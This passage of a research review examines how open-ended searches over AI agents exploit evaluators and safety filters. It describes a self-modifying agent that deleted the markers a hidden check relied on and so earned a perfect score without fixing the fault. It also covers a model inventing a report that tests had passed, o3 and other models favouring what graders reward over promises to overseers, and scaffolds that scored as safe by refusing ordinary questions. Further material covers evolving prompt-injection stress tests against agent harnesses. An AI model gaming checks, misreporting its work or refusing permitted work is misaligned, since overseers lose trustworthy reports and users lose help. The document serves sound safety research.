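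No short rule separates the questions that made a guard drop its role from those that didn't. The researchers could have banned the phrases that worked, but those phrases can be reworded in a huge number of ways that a language model would still accept. A stronger model would probably have been harder to mislead, but nobody could have proved that it had no such weakness, whereas the repaired graph evaluator can be proved never to overrate an answer.

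### What an exact test can and cannot fix

Fixed tests differ from learned filters mainly in how a gap can be closed once someone finds it. A programmer who finds that a test accepts an empty list can rule out every empty list at once, whereas each round of retraining the digit classifier only added examples.

Fixing one gap in a test may leave another close by, however. In another anecdote from Lehman and colleagues, a researcher evolved simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into tall towers instead of jumping. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole that toppled over and swung its foot into the air. In a group of physicists' model of carbon, evolution placed every atom at the same point. The physicists patched the model,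 got a second set of impossible results, and gave up the collaboration.

Repairs to a test are also limited by how precisely people can define what it should check. Nobody can define a harmless program as exactly as a sorted list, but some parts of safety, such as a ban on network access, do have precise definitions. Exact tests can cover those parts, leaving less of the judgement to a classifier.

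None of these searches rewarded novelty. Ofria's organisms competed to copy themselves, GenProg selected for passing tests, Sakana's system for speed, and AlphaEvolve for its evaluators' scores. Sakana's system encouraged varied proposals but did not score kernels higher for being different. These cases therefore support the general claim that selection finds gaps in a test, but they provide little evidence about what novelty pressure adds.

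These cases do suggest one way novelty pressure could make matters worse. People noticed the exploits because they changed the results: copying rates rose when they should have stayed level, perfect scores appeared unexpectedly, and an area came out smaller than a theorem allows. Selection for performance had put the exploits among the top results, where people were looking. In a quality-diversity search, a wrongly accepted candidate could survive only because its cell was empty. It would produce no suspicious score, so someone would have to inspect that cell to find it.

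## A self-modifying coding agent and a hidden check

Most of the programs in the previous cases exploited a test without changing it, but GenProg's file-deleting repair damaged the test itself. Candidates have more chances to do this when they are agents that edit their own code and a check depends on what that code records. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case from a search for better coding agents. In a side experiment, one agent earned a perfect score for fixing a fault in itself, although the fault remained.

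### How the agents rewrite themselves

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each rewrite on coding tasks instead.

Each agent is Python code wrapped around a language model, and only the code changes. The first agent had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from the archive. A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes one improvement, which the parent writes into a copy of its own code. This copy, the child, then attempts the benchmark.

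A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, since an agent without that ability could not produce children of its own. The rule doesn't test for safety or require the child to solve as many tasks as its parent. On the main benchmark, about 51% of the agents could edit a codebase, and the system discarded the rest.

The choice of parents favours agents that score well and have few working children. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, use a similar rule and give it in full. An agent with score α and n working children gets the weight

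w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where m is the mean score of the three best agents so far. The chance of becoming a parent is an agent's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose m is 0.5. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores only 0.3 but has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to pick it. No weight is ever zero, and any agent in the archive may serve as a stepping stone.

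On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks after 80 iterations, up from 20% for the first agent. The underlying model was a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Versions of the search with less exploration did worse, reaching 39.7% when the best agent was always chosen as the parent and 23% when no archive was kept.

There is some reason to believe that these gains were real. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages that was not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. The search might have fitted itself to SWE-bench's official tests, because the step that proposed improvements could read them, although the agents could not see them while solving the tasks. But an exploit of those tests would probably not have raised the score on Polyglot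 as well.

### The fault and the check

The side experiment used the same search to fix a fault in the language model. When Claude's input was very long, it tended to write out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one example, it reported that six database tests had all passed in a thousandth of a second, explained why that speed was expected, and declared the bug fixed, although no test had run. A user who trusted this report would have accepted unchecked code, so the experiment is a fair small-scale model of a safety filter, with invented tool calls as the unsafe behaviour.

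Zhang and colleagues needed an automatic way to tell invented tool calls from real ones. The agent's code inserted special markers whenever it used a tool, and a checking function then searched the model's own text for those markers. A marker there meant the model had imitated the record of a tool call.

Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks, on the assumption that an agent that invents tool calls in one task will probably do so in others. On each task, an agent earned one point if the check found no invented calls, and a second if it had also used tools in every call to Claude. Its final score, from 0 to 2, was the average over the three tasks.

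The search ran for 150 iterations and produced two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result. If the scheme awarded whole points, it earned five of six, which is possible only if the check found no invented calls on any task and the agent missed one point for using tools. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use, to detect invented calls better, and then tried several remedies. One remedy deleted an invented call from the output when the code determined that no tool had run. The model can still invent calls, but deleting them can stop later steps from relying on them. Zhang and colleagues write that agent 96 addressed the fault "to some extent" without objective hacking.

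Agent 114, only two modifications away from the first agent, scored a perfect 2.0, but Zhang and colleagues found that it had not solved the problem. Its last modification removed the markers, which it had been told not to change, so the check could no longer recognise an invented call. The new code instead stored the tool's name, input and result together in one structured record. A comment in the code describes this as using a structured format instead of text markers, and a reviewer who didn't know about the check could easily have taken it for routine tidying.

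The published account doesn't show whether the language model made this edit to defeat the check. Intent wasn't necessary, because a search that tries 150 modifications and ranks the results by score will favour a lucky edit just as much as a deliberate one.

### What hiding the check achieved

The agents could not read the checking functions while modifying themselves. Zhang and colleagues say that objective hacking "occurs more frequently" when those functions are visible, but they give no rates and don't say how many runs they compared, so the size of the effect is unknown. Its direction is plausible, because an agent that can read a check can see exactly what would satisfy it. Hiding the functions did not prevent hacking altogether, as agent 114's perfect score shows.

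The check was also only partly hidden. The agents couldn't see its code, but the markers were in the program that each agent was editing, and the instruction to leave them alone suggested that something depended on them. Each score gave the search a little more information about what the check would accept.

The experiment relied mainly on hiding the check from the agent, rather than on protecting the evidence the check used. If the sandbox had recorded the tool calls, an agent that rewrote its own logging could not have removed that evidence. More simply, the experiment could have failed any agent whose log contained no markers, since an agent can't repair a codebase without using tools. Either measure would have caught this particular edit. A safety filter that relies on a program's own record of what it did has the same weakness, even if it judges accurate records correctly.

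### Was novelty responsible?

The experiment provides little evidence that novelty pressure caused the hack. Agent 114 had the highest score in the archive, so a search that selected only for performance would have kept it too. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of the system without an archive and with greedy parent selection, but reported only how many coding tasks the resulting agents solved. Running those versions on the hallucination task and counting the hacks would have helped separate the effects of novelty pressure from those of performance pressure.

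The search also rewards novelty only in a loose sense. *Hyperagents* calls the factor 1/(1 + n) a "novelty bonus", but n is the number of children an agent has, so the factor doesn't measure how the agent differs from others. Two nearly identical agents with no children both get the full bonus. The system has no behaviour descriptor, and the admission rule accepts a working copy of an existing agent as readily as a new design.

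Exploration may still have helped the search reach the hack. Agent 114's parent was only one modification away from the first agent. If the agents are numbered in order of creation, as seems likely, the search had already made more than a hundred agents when it produced agent 114 from that parent. A search that always built on its latest or best agent would probably have stopped using that parent long before. But the hack took only two modifications, so a simpler search could also have found it by chance near the start.

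The rule for choosing parents would also have encouraged the search to build on the mistake. Agent 114 had the top score and, at first, no children, which gave it the largest possible weight. Each working child would then have reduced that weight, to half its original value after one and a third after two. The bonus for having few children therefore slows the growth of a bad lineage once it has started, much as crowding does in novelty search. But the children could inherit the lack of markers and score just as well, and each would start with the full bonus.

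### The safeguards around the search

Zhang and colleagues ran all agents in isolated sandboxes with limited time and network access. The agents could change only their own Python code. The researchers monitored these changes and did not deploy any agent in a real development environment. The archive recorded every change, so anyone could trace an agent back to its ancestors. These measures limit the harm an agent can do and make a hack easier to investigate, but they don't make the score more accurate.

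The researchers found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. This is reassuring about these runs, though the agents worked on programming exercises and had few opportunities to do harm. It is weaker evidence of how selection would affect safety over many more generations. The researchers warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. They are confident that their own experiments were never unsafe but think that scaled-up versions could be.

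One of their suggestions is to build safety principles into the system from the start. A self-modifying agent might drop those principles, so they propose exploring a part of the system that agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. They did not build or test such a part.

The case of agent 114 suggests that such a part would also have to collect its own evidence. This is easy to do for tool calls and network traffic but harder for the reasons behind an agent's decisions.

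### When agents can edit the way they improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine contains one more fixed part, the handwritten procedure that turns logs into a proposed improvement. This procedure was designed for coding, and the original system made little progress on other kinds of task. *Hyperagents* removes this limit. Each candidate is a hyperagent, a single program containing a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that modifies the program. Since the meta agent can also modify itself, the search can change the way it proposes improvements as well as the task agents it produces.

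Zhang, Zhao and colleagues evolved hyperagents to predict whether conferences would accept research papers and to write reward functions for a simulated robot. They then had the evolved meta agents produce graders for a new task, olympiad mathematics. Within 50 iterations, the best graders reached a median accuracy of 63%, while those produced by the original meta agent stayed at 0%, mostly because their answers were not in the required format. The comparison therefore exaggerates the difference in skill, but it shows that a method of improvement can carry over from one task to another. A method that exploits evaluators could presumably carry over too, though the researchers did not test this.

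Some hyperagents also created a memory for themselves, where they recorded the scores of earlier generations, why each change had worked or failed, and what to try next. In the paper-review task, one hyperagent recorded that generation 66 had accepted 94% of papers and was right only 52% of the time. It planned for the next version to reject 55% to 65% of papers, including borderline ones.

This isn't cheating, since conferences do reject most papers and a reviewer should know that. But part of a gain in accuracy can come from matching the rejection rate without judging papers any better. Testing on separate papers with a similar mix of decisions would not reveal the difference, and the researchers list controlling for acceptance rates as a future improvement. The same kind of memory would help a search learn what a hidden safety filter blocks, because every later generation could use what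 was learned from one rejection.

The hyperagents cannot modify the evaluator, the task data, the underlying language model, the number of iterations or, except in one experiment, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they imposed these limits partly for safety and to prevent evaluation gaming. The earlier paper gave the cost of computing as the reason for keeping its search loop fixed. Both papers present letting agents modify more of the loop as a direction for future work.

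In the exception, the researchers started with random parent selection and let the hyperagents rewrite it. In all five runs, the hyperagents soon replaced it with rules that combined performance with a bonus for parents that had few children. One later version added separate bonuses for diversity and recency. With the rewritten rules, the average test score was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random selection and 0.53 for the handwritten rule, but these differences were not statistically significant. For a safety filter, the rewritten rules matter more than the scores, because an engineer may test the filter in a search that selects only for performance, and the search may later rewrite its selection rule to reward novelty as well.

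The paper treats evaluation gaming as an instance of Goodhart's law and recommends diverse, periodically refreshed evaluations, additional measures, held-out tests and human oversight. The hyperagents had no access to the test tasks, but the authors acknowledge that this prevents only direct leaks and that the agents could still game the training score. They also think self-improving systems may come to change faster than people can audit them. They conclude that safety will depend increasingly on how faithful and robust the evaluation is, and not only on transparency or constraints on the learning algorithm.

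That conclusion fits the case of agent 114, where the sandbox worked but the evaluation failed. But a refreshed evaluation helps only if it doesn't share the old one's blind spot, and the conclusion leaves open the hard problem of how to ensure that.

### Language models that side with their grader

A language model writes the modifications in all these searches. The argument about blind spots has so far assumed that it writes them without regard to the filter, and that only selection favors the ones the filter misses. That assumption may be too optimistic if the model tries to work out what a grader rewards.

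Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research tested for this tendency, which they call reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

A summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives a simple example of reward-seeking. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but stray text in the input described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

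Such examples are hard to interpret, because a model may suspect a test and respond to that. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed instead of telling it anything in the prompt. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader preferred one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party preferred and never showed a model acting on those preferences. If both copies follow the same party, their behaviour will differ, and the direction of the difference shows which party's preference influences the model more.

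In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then received a coding task it could complete only with that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

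The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it read any of the documents, so believing the grader wanted results did not make it less honest. Believing the grader wanted honesty made it keep its word, even though, according to the same documents, the leadership preferred finishing the task.

Højmark and colleagues also measured harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of tasks. On average, the grader's preference gained influence during training, whether the documents set it against the user, the leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap between their influence changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions were only better at absorbing the documents.

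Two models that Redwood Research, another AI-safety organisation, had trained with reinforcement learning are a closer comparison to agent 114. They could pass their coding tasks by editing the test files, and both learned to do so. In a test of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so for gpt-oss-120b at least, learning one exploit seems to have come with a broader tendency to favour what graders reward.

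None of this training rewarded novelty, but it suggests that an open-ended search can involve optimizing for a score twice, once when developers train the language model and again when the search selects among the model's proposals. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial form of Goodhart's law fits plain novelty search poorly, but it fits better if the model that writes the candidates aims to pass the filter.

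Hiding the filter would then offer less protection, since a model can guess at a grader it can't see. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 reasoned about graders in about 30% of runs and looked for or read the grader in up to a third of samples. Keeping the filter's code inaccessible would at least stop a model from finding or reading it.

The evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and a developer would normally add safety training before release. Training on invented documents may also change a model in ways the researchers did not intend. They did not put a reward-seeking model inside a search with an archive, and agent 114 ran on a different, older Claude model, so these results can't settle whether its edit was an accident.

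## Agent design searches that score safety as well as ability

The Darwin Gödel Machine ranked its agents on coding tasks alone. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), which describes a similar system, suggests adding safety tests to the benchmarks that each agent faces before it can produce the next one. If safety counts towards the score, the search favours safer candidates, not merely those that get past a filter. But it can also favour agents that do less, because they often score as safer. Two searches over agent designs have included safety in the score, and they dealt with this problem differently.

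### How AgentBreeder groups and selects designs

Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, searched for better scaffolds, which are programs that organise several calls to a language model. For instance, one call might propose an answer and others criticise it. The search began with seven hand-written scaffolds. In each generation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten new ones by altering one existing scaffold or combining two, and GPT-4o mini handled the calls inside every scaffold.

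AgentBreeder forms its niches during the search, whereas MAP-Elites needs a grid defined in advance. An embedding model turns each scaffold's name and code into 12 numbers, which serve as the behaviour descriptor. Every generation, a clustering algorithm regroups the whole population, putting scaffolds together when their numbers lie within a set distance of one another. The descriptor reflects how the code reads more than what it does, so two scaffolds that behave alike can land in different groups.

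Within each group, the search selects scaffolds by their capability and safety scores. It draws parents at random from the Pareto front, which contains the scaffolds that no other member of the group beats on one score without scoring lower on the other. Suppose four scaffolds have (capability, safety) scores of (80, 30), (70, 60), (65, 50) and (40, 95). The third is not on the front because the second beats it on both scores. The fourth is on the front despite having the lowest capability score, because it has the highest safety score.

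Barring ties, the scaffold with the highest safety score in its group is always on the front. A scaffold whose inflated safety score is the highest in its group therefore remains a possible parent until another scaffold gets a higher one. A scaffold alone in its group is also on the front whatever its scores, just as the first candidate in an empty MAP-Elites cell is kept whatever its score.

To measure safety, the researchers gave each scaffold 100 harmful requests from the SaladData benchmark, reworded to get past a model's defences. A language model then judged the responses by answering yes-or-no questions based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The researchers measured capability with tests of reading comprehension (DROP), general knowledge (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and did a separate run of 20 generations for each test.

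### How much of the safety gain was real

The table gives results on held-out questions. "Chosen" marks the scaffold that Rosser and Foerster judged best overall in each run. The seven starting scaffolds scored at most 40.8% on safety and between 85.2% and 87.2% on helpfulness.

| Run and scaffold | Capability | Best starting capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, chosen | 62.0% | 78.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
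| MMLU, chosen | 84.0% | 81.6% | 84.4% | 76.0% |
| GPQA, chosen | 36.8% | 32.4% | 49.2% | 86.8% |
| GPQA, highest safety | 31.2% | 32.4% | 95.2% | 49.6% |
| GPQA, highest capability | 39.2% | 32.4% | 52.0% | 57.6% |

The paper reports an average safety gain of 79.4%, which *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites as evidence that scaffold design matters for safety. That gain is relative to the safest starting scaffold, which scored 40.8%. The three chosen scaffolds averaged 73.2%, or 32.4 percentage points higher. Nearly all of the gain came from two runs. In the third, the chosen scaffold scored 49.2%, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the starting scaffold.

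Rosser and Foerster also say that capability held steady or improved. It did in the MMLU and GPQA runs, but the scaffold they chose for DROP did worse than six of the seven that run started from. The largest capability gain they report, 21% on GPQA, came from a scaffold they did not choose, whose helpfulness had fallen to 57.6%.

The highest safety score, 95.2%, came from refusing. The GPQA scaffold that reached it tended to answer "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to questions outside its domain. Rosser and Foerster caught this by testing helpfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and excluded such scaffolds when they picked the best. But helpfulness was not one of the search's objectives, so refusing scaffolds could still produce offspring during the run. Refusal was also close to one of the seven safety changes that Claude could be told to make, a fail-safe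 that returns a default answer when it detects harmful patterns.

The chosen DROP scaffold kept nearly all its helpfulness, so it can't have refused everything. The chosen MMLU scaffold lost about ten points, so some of its safety gain may come from refusing more requests. TruthfulQA is a weak test of subtler over-caution because its questions don't resemble attacks. A scaffold that refused every suspiciously worded request, even harmless ones, could still score well on both safety and helpfulness.

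The size of the gain also depends on a baseline that varied between experiments. One starting scaffold, which assigns expert roles, gave safe responses 18.0% of the time in this experiment and 53.6% of the time in another that used the same safety questions, a difference far beyond the stated margins of error. Measured against 53.6%, the average gain would be about 37%. Rosser and Foerster also tested three scaffolds from an earlier search that had selected for capability alone. These averaged 64.8% on safety, not far below the 73.2% of the scaffolds selected for safety as well. Nobody measured the helpfulness of these three scaffolds, so refusals may account for some of the 64.8% too.

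AgentBreeder has two other modes. One ignores safety, and its best scaffolds averaged 47.1% on the safety benchmark. The other rewards unsafe responses, although its instructions to Claude never ask for unsafe designs. Its most harmful scaffold gave unsafe responses 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the worst starting scaffold. The paper concludes that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find, but the difference between those two rates is within the margins of error, and the starting scaffolds left little room to get worse. The most capable scaffold from the same run gave unsafe responses 26% of the time, a lower rate than any starting scaffold had.

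None of the experiments removed the grouping by embedding while keeping both scores, so they don't show whether the pressure for variety helped the search find safe designs, helped it find the refusal trick, or made no difference.

### A search whose candidates must stay useful

*Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evolves harnesses, the code around a language model that controls what the model reads, which tools it may use and which of its actions need checking. A harness must be useful to have offspring. The threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. A harness that ignored all outside text would be safe, but many ordinary tasks require following instructions found in such text.

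*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent allowed to edit its harness may remove the safety restrictions in it, and recommends keeping safeguards outside the harness. Wang and colleagues instead evolve the safeguards themselves, but keep the tests, the tools and the record of results in a separate program that no candidate can change. A harness therefore can't remove the evidence its check relies on, the way agent 114 did.

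The main benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 user tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and 28 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in its area gives 560 attack cases. Code, rather than a language model, checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded. A further test gives the agent each of the 28 goals as a legitimate request from its user. This exposes a harness that blocks attacks by making the agent unable to carry out such requests at all.

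The method has three stages:

1. The search evolves harnesses against the fixed benchmark. GPT-5 reads records of a parent's successes and failures, and a separate GPT-5 agent writes one modified copy. Parents come from the Pareto front of the security and usefulness scores. The program first draws each score at random from the range that the test results support, so a harness that completes 27 of 60 tasks isn't ruled out by one that completes 28.
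2. A second search evolves stress tests against harnesses that passed the first stage. It targets cases that a harness had handled both usefully and safely, and changes only the attacker's text. A stress test counts if the attack now succeeds and the agent still completes the user's task.
3. The harness search resumes, with resistance to the stress tests as an additional objective.

To become a parent, a harness must keep at least 80% of the starting harness's successes on every measure of usefulness. The starting harness completed 27 of the 60 ordinary tasks, so a candidate has to complete at least 22. GPT-5 can still read about harnesses that fall short when it writes new ones. Because every candidate is compared with the starting harness, small losses can't keep adding up over generations, as the deletions of safeguards did in So and colleagues' experiment.

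### Before and after the stress tests

With GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, 50.4% of attacks on the starting harness succeeded. The rate fell to 9.3% after the first stage and 3.0% after the third. The final harness completed 28 of the 60 ordinary tasks, one more than the original, and 219 of the 560 tasks under attack, up from 202. It still carried out 25 of the 28 attacker goals when the user legitimately asked for them, down from all 28, so blanket refusal can't explain the drop in successful attacks.

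The archive helped in the first stage. A search that always modified its latest harness reached 28.0% at best, then drifted back up to 44.1%. One that picked parents at random from all the useful harnesses reached 19.1%. Keeping old candidates as possible parents can preserve a filter's mistakes, but it also lets a search return to a safer design after a bad change.

It is harder to say how much the stress tests added. Wang and colleagues ran a comparison search from the same saved state with the same budget but no stress tests. Among harnesses at least as useful as the final one on all three measures, the lowest number of successful attacks was 17 out of 560 with stress tests and 146 without. This comparison favors the search with stress tests because its own winning harness set the threshold for usefulness. A harness from the other search that completed one fewer ordinary task would be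 excluded, however safe it was. Under the more lenient 80% rule, the search with stress tests found four harnesses that allowed at most 32 successful attacks, and the search without them found one. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small, which makes it weak evidence if each search ran only once.

They also replaced the evolved stress tests with an equal number that followed fixed rules. That search also reached a 3.0% attack rate, but its best harness was less useful. More varied tests were apparently enough to reach that rate, and adapting them to the harnesses mainly helped preserve usefulness.

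On a second benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, attack success fell only from 82.6% to 62.0%, and helpfulness fell from 54.8% to 48.3%. A classifier, rather than code, scored safety on this benchmark, but the agent also used a smaller model and the benchmark covers a wider range of risks. The weaker results therefore don't show that a classifier guides a search less well than code does.

### What the test generator can reach

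Evolving tests alongside candidates partly solves the problem with a fixed test set, because new stress tests start from the harnesses the search has produced. These tests also expose weaknesses that the harnesses share. Of 82 stress tests on AgentDyn that left the user's task intact, 43 also succeeded against all four other harnesses tried, including the original.

The generator can reword the attacker's text, but it can't add new goals, attack through another channel or change what counts as harm. GPT-5 wrote both the harnesses and the stress tests, so the tests could omit an attack that GPT-5 wouldn't generate, and the harnesses could lack a defense against it.

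Results with a different agent model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, depended heavily on the choice of test. Wang and colleagues transferred a harness to this model without evolving it further and compared the harness with ROPE, a hand-designed defence that allows a sensitive detail in an action only if it can trace that detail to a trusted source.

| Defence | Benchmark attacks that succeeded | Stress tests that succeeded | User tasks completed under benchmark attack |
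|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 180 of 560 | 58 of 82 | 341 of 560 |
| Evolved harness | 5 of 560 | 15 of 82 | 355 of 560 |
| ROPE | 25 of 560 | 3 of 82 | 258 of 560 |

The evolved harness let through 0.9% of the benchmark attacks but 18% of the stress tests, even though the search had used both. ROPE let through about 4% of each and completed far fewer tasks. The stress tests were harder on the evolved harness because the generator had kept attacks that got past related harnesses. Even so, anyone who looked only at the benchmark would have judged the evolved harness more secure than ROPE, while the stress tests showed the opposite.

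Wang and colleagues ran the cycle once and report no new search for stress tests against the final harness. In the Rainbow Teaming work, a renewed search found more successful attacks on the repaired model, so the 3.0% figure probably understates how often a determined attacker would succeed.

### Tests the searches had not seen

AgentBreeder's final safety scores come from new questions in SaladData, the same benchmark the search used. A design could still score well because it suits SaladData's style of attack or its judge's mistakes, though not because it memorised the questions. The refusals showed up on TruthfulQA, the only test of a different kind.

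*Evolution Under Fire* has less evidence from unseen tests. The 560 cases behind the 3.0% figure also guided the search, and the paper says that its stress-test results are "not treated as held-out measurements". An automatic check in some runs rejected harnesses that contained benchmark identifiers or copied attack text, but this prevents only the crudest fitting to the test cases. The test with a model new to the search still used cases the search had seen. In the closest thing to an unseen test, harnesses evolved with adaptive stress tests did about as well on the rule-based set as harnesses evolved with that set, which suggests that their protection extended beyond the attacks they had met.

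Related projects have held out more tasks for testing. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) evolved a safety harness on 15 tasks, keeping an edit only if safety rose and usefulness did not fall. On 185 other tasks from the same benchmark, attack success fell from 8.6% to 5.5%. On AgentHarm, a benchmark the search never used, the harm score fell from 19.8% to 9.8%, and the share of harmful requests refused rose from 78.4% to 86.4%. The AgentHarm result is more convincing because GPT-5.5 both wrote the edits and judged the first benchmark, whereas a different model judged AgentHarm.

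An adaptive attack on the finished defence is a harder test. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) let an attacker refine its prompts using the defended agent's responses, and scored the defence against the strongest prompt found. They report that their evolved defences still beat hand-designed ones. *CoDeL* (2026) evolved a defender together with its attackers, then tested it on two sets of attacks that adapt to whatever defence they face. On one set, 8.1% of attacks succeeded against the defender without retraining it, compared with 18.9% for the best alternative. Both sets used the environment in which the defender had trained, so only the attacks were unfamiliar.

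The approach has also carried over to real cases in a neighbouring field, the detection of state propaganda accounts. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a detector against ten kinds of simulated account, which had different starting points and goals and learned to evade detection. The detector missed 65% fewer of these evasive accounts than one trained only on archived campaigns, with a similar rate of false alarms. On real campaigns by actors absent from its training, its F1 score, which combines missed accounts and false alarms, was 0.81, against 0.62 for the other detector.

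### When the judge evolves too

In all the agent searches above, the judge that decides whether a response is unsafe stays fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge evolve too, though its judges assess quality rather than safety. For example, the system improves agents that write research papers together with the AI reviewers that grade the papers. One reviewer stays fixed for a stretch of the search, so all the writers face the same standard. A challenger can then replace it only by scoring higher on a fixed set of examples, some of them papers that people had accepted or rejected. When the reviewer is replaced, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one, so those scores can't influence which agents become parents.

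The search also keeps the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewards new reviewers for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that was equally strict with papers by people and by AI. A separate panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by writers this reviewer guided, compared with 21.8% for a search with a fixed reviewer.

A safety filter could learn in the same way from the candidates it accepts, which would always come from the region the search had reached. But most candidates that a decent filter accepts are safe, so rewarding its successor for rejecting all of them would teach it to reject safe candidates, unless someone first picked out the unsafe ones. The fixed examples would limit the damage, because a filter that rejected everything would do badly on the safe examples. However, they would not show whether the new filter had become worse on candidates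 unlike any of the examples.

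## Making the filter more reliable on unfamiliar candidates

In tests, the safety classifiers that screen language models' inputs and outputs usually perform worse on data from sources they weren't trained on. The drop is sometimes severe, and its size depends on how the new data differ from the training data.

### Safety classifiers on unfamiliar inputs

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets of harmless and malicious prompts and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity. In the usual test, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, the classifier ranked a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin instead left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2%. Across four language models, the gap between the two tests ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage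 points.

One reason is that many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could succeed by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source, and it was right 96.6% of the time. But datasets containing both kinds of prompt also showed a gap, and standard remedies such as adversarial training, class balancing and re-weighting did not close it.

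Other results vary widely. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that similar classifiers scored above 98% on familiar data and lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that ten ready-made guard models all did worse on newly written prompts than on public ones, though the new set was small and deliberately hard. By contrast, the classifiers in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) were trained on one dataset and transferred "relatively well" to three others. The classifier in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) did about as well as usual on three of four risk topics left out of its training, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, fell to 62.2%. Those topics came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so their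 style was probably familiar. Fomin's results suggest that new topics from the same dataset are an easier test than a new dataset.

A single filter may also have too many kinds of danger to cover. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, built a benchmark of 32,460 human-labelled samples in 15 unsafe categories. They found that sending each input to a specialised classifier generalised better to unfamiliar data than using a strong single classifier. But a new kind of candidate might not fit any speciality.

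None of these studies used a search to choose its inputs, so they are relevant only to the first step of the four-step argument, the drift away from the filter's training data. Designers of molecules and proteins have more experience with using learned predictors inside a search.

### A second predictor as a control

Drug designers often search for molecules that a learned predictor rates as active against a biological target. They rely on the predictor because laboratory tests are slow and expensive, so they can't immediately check whether a high-scoring molecule is really active. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, devised a control that needs no laboratory. They split the known molecules for a target into two random halves and trained three predictors of the same type. They trained the first on one half and used its score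 to guide the search. They trained the second on the same half with a different random seed, and the third on the other half. The search did not use the scores of the second and third predictors.

If a molecule scores well because it has the features that make molecules active, the predictor guiding the search and both control predictors should rate it highly. If only the guiding predictor does, the search has probably found a quirk of that predictor or its data. Renz and colleagues tested this on three targets with three search methods, including a genetic algorithm. The guiding score kept rising, while both control scores ended up lower than it on average and sometimes fell. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the work, the gap was larger for the control trained on different data than for the one with a different seed. Renz and colleagues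 recommended stopping a search once the control scores stop rising.

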